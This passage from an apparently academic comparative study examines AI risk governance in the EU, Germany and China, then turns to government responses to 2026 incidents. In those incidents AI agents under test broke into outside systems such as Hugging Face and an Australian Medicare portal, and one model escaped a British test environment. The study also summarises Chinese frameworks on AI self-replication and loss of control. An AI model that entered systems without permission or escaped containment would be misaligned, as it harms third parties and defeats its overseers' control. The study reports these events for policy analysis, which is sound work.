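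As scheduled, the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It sent out requests for information that month. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British AI Security Institute has no comparable powers.

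Germany was slow to prepare for the Act. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise it. The Bundestag's digital committee questioned experts in May 2024 about how much freedom Germany would have in applying the Act (German Bundestag, *Protokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024), but it did not hold its hearing on the implementing bill until 23 March 2026. The parties again proposed the witnesses, and the Christian Democrats invited Bitkom (German Bundestag, *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen*, 2026).

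The bill makes the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy, the main supervisor. Authorities that already check particular products would mostly continue to do so, with help from a centre of expertise at the agency. The Data Ethics Commission proposed a similar arrangement in 2019.

German governments have pressed for lighter rules. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for the models underlying AI systems. They proposed that companies follow codes of conduct, without sanctions at first, and argued that the danger lay in how people used AI rather than in the technology. Two years later, at a summit in Berlin, Germany and France called for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus the next day.

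The delay by itself is weak evidence against a German preference for clear law made in advance. The technical standards companies need to apply the high-risk rules were late, and a government that values legal certainty might well prefer to wait for them. The Omnibus also set new dates instead of leaving the start to officials' discretion.

The 2023 position is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it would have had lawmakers rely on companies' promises where the technology was newest and the categories least settled. The focus on use also resembles the American product framing, although this focus has serious defenders in Germany. Büthe and colleagues, most of them based in Munich, suggest that governing the uses and abuses of AI may work better than governing a technology that changes so quickly.

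National interest offers a simpler explanation. In 2023 Germany hoped that the start-up Aleph Alpha would become a European competitor to OpenAI, and France had similar hopes for Mistral. Many German manufacturers also build AI into machines and cars. Industry had been asking for restraint for years. When the study commission reported, the internet industry association eco (2020) warned against "excessively strict up-front regulations". Different coalitions governed in 2023 and 2025, so the pressure does not seem to come from one party's ideology.

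Liability rules show a similar split between law and industry's wishes. The Data Ethics Commission had recommended revising the EU's product liability rules, which dated from the 1980s. In 2024 the EU adopted a new directive that treats software, including AI, as a product, and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. European legislators thus decided in advance a question American courts were still considering in the ChatGPT cases. But in 2025 the European Commission dropped a second proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault.

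The expectation about Germany fits its commissions much better than its ministers. The commissions proposed legal categories and paid attention to economic and political power. The ministers accepted the categories but tried to loosen the duties attached to them, and they paid less attention to power, except when they worried about depending on foreign technology. Germany's 2004 crop law also combined strict rules with concern for who would bear the costs, but companies had less success in softening those rules.

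### A European civic epistemology or a compromise?

Millstone's review in Issues in Science and Technology lists the EU as one of the four polities that Jasanoff compares in *Designs on Nature*, and the book has a chapter called "A Question of Europe". However, the five dimensions of civic epistemology describe countries and are difficult to apply to the EU. Jasanoff notes that the EU partly followed the American move towards regulating biotechnology by type of product. It also kept special rules for genetically engineered organisms, so it was already combining two framings.

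The AI Act is a similar combination. Its risk classes have a close German precedent, and the CE mark and the technical standards come from decades of EU product law. The computing threshold resembles the one in Biden's 2023 order. The Code's tests draw on methods that American companies and the British institute helped develop, and its drafters included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian researcher who had supported California's SB 1047. These elements reflect different ideas of proof, since the ranking software gets its CE mark through paperwork its maker has checked, while a frontier model must undergo experiments.

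This combination is arguably itself a European civic epistemology. EU officials regularly turn political arguments into legal categories, ask standards bodies to translate these into technical requirements, and let companies declare that they comply. They do this for toys and machinery as well as AI. The CE mark serves as a kind of public demonstration that a product complies. If this argument is right, Europeans accept a product partly because they trust the procedure behind the mark, even though few could describe it.

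But a civic epistemology also includes what citizens expect, and people who trust the CE mark on a kettle may not trust it on software that rejects job applicants. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, and Germans can turn to works councils that many other Europeans don't have. People in Cologne, Dublin and Warsaw may therefore need different reasons to trust the same program with the same mark. For now, "negotiated mixture" describes the EU's approach better. It also more easily explains why governments could postpone central parts of the Act two years after adopting it, since they can revise a compromise once their bargaining positions change.

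## China: AI risk as a matter of security and social order

Every polity discussed so far holds competitive elections and lets campaigners attack the government's experts in public, whereas China's leaders face no such elections and censors limit what people can say about them. Yet Chinese officials list job losses and changing attitudes to family life among the risks of AI, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the United States, an executive order included similar worries about jobs, but the next president revoked it. In Britain, the institute that tests AI models does not work on job losses.

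A Chinese civic epistemology could explain this difference only if China has one. Jasanoff's comparison with India shows that the concept extends beyond the West, but India, like the West, has elections and open political dispute. The way Chinese people argued about GM food is better evidence that the concept applies to China.

### GM food and the "Big Experts"

The sociologist Joy Zhang (2015), in *The ‘credibility paradox’ in China’s science communication*, applied the concept to China. She interviewed 21 environmental and biomedical scientists in Beijing, Wuhan and Hangzhou. Most of them distinguished "front-line" researchers from "Big Experts" (*da zhuanjia*), senior figures with posts in the scientific and political establishment who speak for their field in public. In Germany, affiliation with the right institution makes an expert more believable, but Zhang's interviewees thought official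 backing made experts less believable in China. One said that when a Big Expert appears, people suspect that the government is manipulating them or covering something up.

A GM crop specialist in Beijing told Zhang that she avoided journalists and considered formal outreach a waste of time. But she sometimes overheard passengers on a train say that they cooked only with peanut oil, because soybean oil might come from GM crops. Speaking as a fellow passenger, she would tell them what she did for a living and explain how the body digests GM proteins. People usually became interested, and a few seemed convinced.

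Zhang's study is small, and she does not claim it is representative. It also relies on scientists' beliefs about public opinion rather than measuring public opinion directly. Front-line researchers may believe that the public trusts them more than it trusts their bosses partly because they like to think so.

The dispute over GM rice supports her account, though. The Ministry of Agriculture issued safety certificates for GM rice and maize in 2009. According to Dialogue Earth, a Greenpeace campaigner objected that the research had been too short to reveal effects on later generations, while a scientist who advised the government on certification replied that intensive studies had found no evidence of environmental harm. In 2013, 61 scientists with government links petitioned the country's leaders about GM crops. ChinaFile's *Paranoia and Public Opinion* notes that the signatories were unnamed,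 so the public could not judge who they were.

The television presenter Cui Yongyuan took his case to the public instead. He travelled to the United States, visited supermarkets and interviewed about thirty officials, academics, campaigners and shoppers. His documentary came out in 2014, during the annual session of the national legislature, and received millions of views within days. Supporters of GM crops called it misleading. Hepeng Jia, who has studied the controversy, finds few organised campaigns against GM food in China and few established scientists supporting them. He argues that scientists lost control of the debate anyway, because people worried about food safety, distrusted vested interests and could say so on new media.

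The certificates expired that summer, and Dialogue Earth's *GM in China* reported little sign that the ministry would renew them. The ministry renewed them in December but still did not let farmers grow GM rice commercially. Nearly a decade later, it licensed companies to sell GM maize and soybean seed. Kim (2018), in *Risk Perception, Trust, and Legitimacy*, describes state policy and public opinion on GM food as moving in opposite directions. Public distrust probably delayed the government without changing its aim. It may not have been the only cause, since ChinaFile also reports anxiety among the elite and fragmented decision-making.

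The Chinese state can also limit such disputes or end them. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, which caused an international scandal. *Publics, Scientists and the State*, a study of the controversy over human genome editing, shows how the state intervened to redraw the boundary between openness and secrecy.

The concept therefore applies to China only in part. In a democracy, voters, courts and journalists can punish officials who use knowledge in ways that differ too much from what citizens expect. Chinese officials can tolerate such a difference for longer, and censorship makes it harder to measure. Chinese government documents about AI are good evidence of how the state reasons but weak evidence of what the public accepts as proof.

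### Three versions of the safety framework

The most detailed of these documents is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Its publisher is TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024. The framework is not binding, but officials use it to plan technical standards, some of which become compulsory.

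TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into two classes. "Inherent" risks, such as false output or poisoned training data, come from the technology. "Application" risks come from its use and fall into four groups: cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical. "Cognitive" risks include personalised feeds that isolate people in "information cocoons" and propaganda campaigns that use AI against a country. Social upheaval and AI "becoming uncontrollable" appear at the end of the list, under ethics.

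Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a third class, "derivative" risks, for the wider effects of many people using AI. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, this class covers job replacement, pressure on energy and other resources, and threats to education and innovation. Most of these are structural risks in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

The treatment of employment changed the most. Version 1.0 had no separate entry on job losses, but it said that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" and treated this as a challenge to a stable social order. The stated worry was how people would view work and having children, rather than whether they would have jobs. Version 2.0 kept that passage and added an economic argument. In Jiang's (2025) translation in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, the argument is that capital,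 technology and data gain primacy, "the value of labor is weakened", and demand for traditional labour falls markedly. A Chinese document can draw on the state's Marxist vocabulary to explain unemployment through the relation between capital and labour, which an official American or British document on AI safety would be unlikely to do.

"Loss of control" (*shikong*) can mean that a machine has stopped following its rules or that people can no longer direct it. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. Version 1.0 used it for a system that fails after misuse or an outside attack, as a self-driving car might. In a separate entry, the committee described an AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. A Chinese official who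 promises to prevent loss of control may mean either danger.

In version 2.0 the committee expanded the second meaning. It wrote that one cannot rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond what people expect, followed by the same sequence of self-replication and competition with humanity for control. It also added the prevention of loss of control to the framework's basic principles. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a new appendix calls for humans to keep the final say at critical stages, and the proposed safeguards include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The committee does not explain how a switch would stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

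Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely. Unlike the EU's AI Act, this method could give hiring software a higher grade once every retailer used it, so it is better suited to harms that come from scale. But the grades are general, and the committee left regulators in each sector to turn them into rules.

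The framework is better at identifying risks than at addressing them. Sheehan and Singer describe its core as the pairing of each risk with a technical countermeasure. This works reasonably well for leaks of personal data, but a standards committee has no technical fix for falling demand for labour. Even for flaws that spread from open models, which anyone can download and modify, Sheehan and Singer found only a recommendation to strengthen assessment.

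TC260 writes in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed human control. The framework keeps its class of derivative risks, but most of the new material concerns AI agents. A Korean column in OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, compares the new appendix on agents to personnel management. An organisation gives each agent an identity and minimal permissions, requires a person's approval for dangerous actions, and withdraws the agent's credentials when the agent is retired.

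### The generative AI rules, from draft to final text

China's binding rules show which concerns officials put first. On 11 April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, the CAC published draft measures on generative AI and gave the public until 10 May to comment. It issued the final text on 13 July with six other bodies, including the ministries responsible for industry, science and the police. The measures took effect on 15 August.

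| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public in China has no access to the service |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
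| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | For services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| After illegal output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Users' real identity | Required | Dropped |
| Fines set by the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None; penalties come from existing laws |
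| Political content | No subversion or separatism | Kept, with a ban on harming the national image added |

Most of the changes helped companies. Chinese legal scholars objected publicly to the requirement that everything a language model writes be true, which no developer can guarantee because the model predicts likely words. The economic planning agency and the industry ministry, which joined the CAC for the final text, also have reason to want a strong AI industry. Officials did not soften the political content rules in the same way. They removed a vague ban on content that might disrupt the economic or social order, but added the national image to the list of things a chatbot must not harm. The exemption from security assessments is also narrower than it looks, because almost any popular chatbot can influence public opinion.

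The CAC does not appear to have published the comments, so nobody outside the government can trace exactly who obtained which change. An American agency making a rule through public consultation has to disclose the comments and respond to the important ones, and a company can sue if the agency doesn't. The Chinese consultation clearly affected the text, but it did not create a public record of competing arguments. A senior environmental scientist described a similar problem to Zhang. Her city's officials regularly asked her to comment on new standards they had already written, without telling her what data they had used.

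The 2023 measures also include a small provision on corporate power. The draft prohibited companies from using their advantages in algorithms, data or platforms to compete unfairly, and the final text also prohibited using them for monopolistic conduct. China already had an antimonopoly law, so the addition probably signaled concern more than it created a new duty.

Since then, the CAC has relied more on standards than on new binding rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI. China still has no general AI law. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports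 that the agencies ask developers to detect and block improper behaviour and to leave the final decision with users. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

### Ministries, academicians and companies

The CAC guides work on the framework but does not write it alone. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 include government-linked technical bodies, research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names a state academy for cyberspace research and the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters.

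This resembles a German commission, where experts from many institutions also produce one text together. But the Bundestag's AI commission printed its members' dissents, while the Chinese framework has only a page of acknowledgements, which lists the participating organisations without describing their disagreements.

Other parts of the government have their own concerns. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in February 2026 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, added model self-awareness, deception and loss of control to an AI safety benchmark that had previously covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in use. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He sees a powerful model as dangerous partly because a rival country controls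 it.

Companies help write the framework, have to follow the standards based on it, and advise on policy. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a joint paper by the university institute Tsinghua AIIG and Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, says that AI could transform employment and alter the balance of power between states. Companies have less reason to emphasise the power AI might give them. Chen's academic commentary, *AI 时代的数智治理*, does discuss "technofeudalism", the idea that the owners of digital platforms are coming to rule over everyone else like feudal lords.

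Chinese experts disagree about catastrophic risk, much as American ones do. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a later report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the same danger but gave it medium-to-low priority, because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI is an AI safety research group, so it may notice warnings more readily than indifference.

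Some of the disagreement is about which past technology AI resembles. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, Su and Jia (2025) warn against the "trap" of comparing it with nuclear weapons. They argue that the two technologies work and spread differently, and that a Cold War model reduces the problem to Washington and Beijing while ignoring everyone else. Weng (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, makes a different nuclear comparison in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. He imagines an AI "Chernobyl" and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. The two arguments are compatible, since one can reject arms control as a model for AI and still want to design AI with the kinds of safeguards used in reactors.

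Other experts keep to a narrower idea of risk. Fang Binxing, an academician best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, co-wrote *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which divides the risks of language models into inherent and application risks. Version 1.0 used the same two classes, but TC260 had added its third by then.

It is hard to tell whether these debates influence officials. Geopolitechs observes that Chinese academics argue intensely about AI governance but seem to have limited effect on policy. Zheng's invitation to brief the Politburo suggests that a few senior scientists are exceptions. In Zhang's terms, they are Big Experts, with more access to the leadership than credibility with the public.

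### Does China recognise structural risk, or only threats to the state?

On one reading of the evidence, China recognises structural risks more readily than Western governments. Each year, its officials have placed employment, resource use and social change in the same framework as cyberattacks. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

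On a more sceptical reading, Chinese officials recognise a structural risk only when it threatens the state. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and treat privacy, discrimination and effects on labour as secondary drivers. They also note that an AI that escapes human control would escape the Communist Party's control. The list of technical risks is also partly political. In version 1.0, the committee placed foreign export restrictions on chips and software among the risks "inherent" in AI systems, next to hidden backdoors. OhmyNews reports that this item remains in version 3.0, along with a principle that nobody should be forced to take sides.

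The sceptical reading can explain too much. Mass unemployment would threaten social stability, so a sceptic can count any official concern about jobs as concern for the state. The same argument would work in a democracy, where unemployment threatens the governing party. A fairer test is whether officials also act on harms that hurt citizens without endangering the government.

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food-delivery riders, whose apps kept shortening the time allowed for each trip until riders ran red lights to avoid penalties. The article caused widespread anger. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms that assign work to protect workers' pay and rest. Angry riders may have posed a small threat to public order, but they hardly threatened the Party. The case suggests that lived experience reported by journalists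 can count as evidence in China if the state allows its publication.

Emotional dependence on chatbots is another example. TC260 listed it as a risk in version 2.0. In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules on human-like AI services that would have required providers to look out for dependent users and remind people to take a break after two hours of use. Rules on these services took effect in July 2026. In the United States, families have had to raise the same problem in lawsuits after a death.

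The opposite test is to look for harms that the state itself might cause. Version 1.0 describes AI that collects information on people's behaviour and status, sorts them into groups and produces "structural" discrimination. But its list of risks does not include a government using AI to watch its citizens or silence critics. The EU, by contrast, restricts how its member states' police use facial recognition, with exceptions. The omission from China's list is the best evidence for the sceptical reading. The 2023 measures also support that reading, since officials kept the political content rules while relaxing most of the others.

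The two readings therefore fit different parts of the evidence. Chinese officials have a broader vocabulary for structural risk than American or British officials do, and have occasionally turned it into duties for companies, but they have not applied it to the state's own power. The framework's 2025 warning about jobs imposes no legal duty by itself, so it is closer to Biden's revoked order than to the content rules that every public chatbot in China has to follow.

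## How governments responded to the AI agent break-ins of 2026

A California bill, a British testing institute and a Chinese standards framework are hard to compare directly because they deal with different dangers. In 2026, however, governments had to respond to many of the same events within a few months of each other.

In 2026, several companies disclosed that AI agents under test or in training had entered outside organisations' systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. Meta reported one case, which it blamed on a mistake by Irregular, the outside company running the test. In June, an OpenAI agent had also opened private files on a statistics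 portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents by October.

### How Jasanoff compares disaster inquiries

In *Restoring reason*, Jasanoff examines how India, Britain and the United States each tried to explain a disaster. Readers can compare the three countries by who investigated, what people accepted as proof and whom they blamed.

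The Indian case is the gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, whose immediate effects killed up to 3,500 people. The government took control of the medical and legal fact-finding but never held a public inquiry that could settle the facts. Victims believed the gas had turned into cyanide in their bodies and said an antidote was helping them. Government experts rejected the theory, and the authorities arrested doctors who gave the treatment. Officials relied on their own experts, while the victims relied on their experience of being ill. Union Carbide blamed a saboteur, while many Indian critics blamed a world order that let multinational companies endanger poor people. In 1989 the company paid $470 million and the government dropped all criminal charges, but activists were still staging hunger strikes in 2004.

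After the BSE crisis, the British government appointed a senior judge, Lord Phillips, to lead an inquiry. He judged the experts largely by common sense. They had proposed protecting only babies from eating the most infectious parts of cattle that were infected but did not yet look ill. Phillips thought anything dangerous to babies was probably somewhat dangerous to adults, so adults should have had some protection too. He criticised the agriculture ministry's secrecy, and the government abolished the ministry. But he excused officials who had made honest mistakes, and warned that readers hoping for "villains or scapegoats" would be disappointed.

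Congress gave the investigation of the September 11 attacks to a bipartisan commission. Its members reached a unanimous account by reconstructing the events in detail and avoiding subjects likely to divide them. They examined whether the intelligence agencies had followed standard methods of analysis and concluded that the agencies had hardly tried. They blamed the lack of any institution that could put scattered information together, and recommended a single director of national intelligence. Like Phillips, they blamed no individual.

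Jasanoff argues that each inquiry followed its country's civic epistemology, but she compares three countries' reactions to three different disasters. Almost any government would examine its intelligence services after a terrorist attack. The 2026 break-ins reduce this problem because governments were reacting to the same few companies. The comparison is still imperfect because most of the companies were American, only some governments could force the companies to answer, and only some governments had been victims. Nobody appears to have died, so governments were also under less pressure to find someone to blame.

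### The United States: several investigations at once

On 9 September two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, separately demanded answers from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Hawley as citing "new, disturbing evidence". Blumenthal was reacting to press reports, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026). American officials did not set up a commission like the 9/11 Commission.

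Hawley held a subcommittee hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group sought a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems, and OpenAI called the suit meritless.

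The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more power to obtain evidence. It sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC is examining whether the companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the investigation is only partly a response to the break-ins.

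FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objects to talking about AI agents as if they were people. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Treating agents as tools makes it easier to hold a company responsible, but the comparison doesn't quite fit because nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Investigators will also have to ask whether the company should have foreseen that they might.

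According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general counts 80 incidents in his November suit against OpenAI and blames a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

This resembles Jasanoff's general account of the United States more than it resembles the September 11 commission. Rival investigators are looking for evidence to use against a company, and lawyers will decide much of what counts as proof. Neither the FTC nor a court appears to have reached a conclusion by December 2026. Hawley's party will also lose control of the committee he has been working through, because Democrats won the Senate. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that Democrat Maggie Hassan will become chair and hold hearings on AI in the new year. She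 announced the hearings after government investigators persuaded chatbots to plan terrorist attacks, which is a problem of misuse rather than of agents leaving a test.

### The European Union and Britain

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission before making the incidents public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's AI Office later judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and used its powers under the AI Act to request information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026, summarising a Euronews report).

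On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

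The Commission mainly asked whether the companies had carried out their existing legal duties. That fits the EU's habit of trusting a product because its maker followed a procedure, but it is uncertain whether the procedure applies here. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test and affects the EU market, as he said happened with Hugging Face. A company could challenge this reading in court. By December the Commission appeared to have accused nobody of breaking the law, though Virkkunen had said it could open investigations.

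Britain's main technical response was the AI Security Institute's August report on unauthorised actions by AI agents, but the institute has no power to rule on who was at fault. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the controls of one of the institute's own test environments.

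Members of Parliament, rather than the institute, addressed who was responsible. In its November report, the Commons business committee blamed gaps in British safeguards more than it blamed any one firm. Phillips had also blamed institutions more than individuals. But the similarity is weak evidence of a British habit, because the MPs had no power over American companies and no well-known British victim to answer to. Unlike Phillips, they were also judging a regulatory system that hardly existed yet.

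### Australia's parliamentary hearing

Australia is a useful addition because it has British-style parliamentary institutions, but its government, unlike Britain's, was a prominent victim. OpenAI learned in August that its agent had entered the Medicare portal on 18 June. It told the government on 10 September by e-mailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

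A 12-member parliamentary committee on AI, made up of Labor, Liberal and independent members, questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who began with an apology and admitted that OpenAI should have told the government much sooner. The committee's chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

Six days later, the committee wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee's members wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies and wanted the security agencies to have early access to new models. A separate government review made 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted them all on 10 November. He promised a law, planned for 2027, that would require companies to report such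 incidents, and a new regulator with power to impose large penalties (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

Australian politicians blamed OpenAI more for the delay in reporting the break-in than for the break-in itself, which Albanese called minor. They also blamed their own laws. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current Australian law and that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Questions also remained about the government's own conduct. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

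The public hearing and the apology resemble British practice, where decision-makers answer to Parliament in person. But Australia promised a regulator five weeks after the hearing, while British ministers were still noncommittal after two years of discussing a law. Australia's experience as a victim explains its speed better than any tradition it shares with Britain. Medicare is also popular, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting, so the government risked little by requiring it.

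### China's indirect response

Chinese officials do not appear to have published an inquiry into the break-ins, but they did comment on the American reaction. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in September, a foreign ministry spokesperson answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports.

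Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack on it, but they refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead. This suited Beijing's argument for open models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) notes that Chinese state media increasingly present open models as an answer to an American "AI Iron Curtain".

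Kimi K3's behaviour in the British test suggests that Chinese developers have reason to worry about their own agents. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks Americans were debating. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, he suggested that developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks" too. The column disagrees, citing a paper co-written by the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that warns agents can be "untrustworthy".

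The lack of an official inquiry in China is weak evidence about the country's civic epistemology, because no Chinese organisation seems to be among the publicly named victims, so officials had no domestic harm to explain. The material on agents in September's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is not clearly a response to the summer's events either, since a new edition was due anyway.

### Evidence in the companies' hands

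In 2026 investigators depended on the companies for evidence far more than they had in any of Jasanoff's three cases. Union Carbide had its own experts and its own theory, but anyone could see that people in Bhopal were sick. An organisation may not notice that an AI agent has read its files. Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its e-mail. Hugging Face, which analysed the attack on its own systems, was better placed than most victims.

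OpenAI said it was searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, partly with its own AI models, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Parliaments and regulators cannot easily repeat such a search. They can demand the results, but they have to trust that the company looked in the right places and that its models identified the incidents there.

Private evaluators could provide a check. In November OpenAI said it would give four outside groups "deep access" to its models and internal records. The groups include METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and Apollo Research, which will study whether models might secretly work against their developers. But Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed beforehand, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. Apollo therefore has less freedom to choose what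 it examines than Lord Phillips had in the BSE inquiry, where he did not need the agriculture ministry's permission.

The evaluators are not always neutral. Irregular made the mistake that let Meta's model reach the internet, and Virkkunen included independent evaluators in her list of organisations that had lost control of agents. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that METR is part of the FTC's investigation. The same few organisations may therefore be investigators of the incidents, witnesses to them and, in some cases, partly responsible for them.

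### Did anyone blame competition?

Several companies had similar failures within months, which suggests a common cause. Rivalry may have pushed them to test powerful agents before they could contain them. If so, the break-ins were partly a structural problem, like the disabled brake in the Uber crash. Or agents may have become capable faster than anyone learned to contain them, which could have happened even without a race.

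No government appears to have made competition between companies a main finding. California's attorney general came closest when he blamed OpenAI's culture of growth and rapid development, but he was suing only OpenAI and didn't need to explain why its rivals had similar trouble. OpenAI's reply that every major developer faces such risks is closer to a structural explanation, though it is also a convenient defence.

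US senators raised competition mainly as a reason for caution about regulation, because they disagreed over whether slowing down would give China the lead. Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds wrote to the White House in November that the country could not rely on individual companies "to solve a problem that spans the entire digital economy". But *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that they asked for better defensive tools and security standards, which would not change the race between companies. The Chinese spokesperson used "vicious competition" to complain about global politics, not to explain the break-ins.

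To test the competition theory, an investigator would need internal records of deadlines, staffing and decisions to skip or shorten safety checks. The questions Virkkunen described do not cover these records. The FTC may be able to obtain them, but under consumer protection law it would use them to show that a particular company had deceived or harmed its customers, not that the whole industry was moving too fast.

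## Surveys, interviews and document studies that compare countries

An analyst who knows Jasanoff's theory may pick the national episodes that suit it. Some research teams have reduced this risk by using the same questions about AI to survey the public, interview experts or analyze policy documents in several countries. None of these teams set out to test civic epistemology, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

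### Worry about AI and trust in regulators

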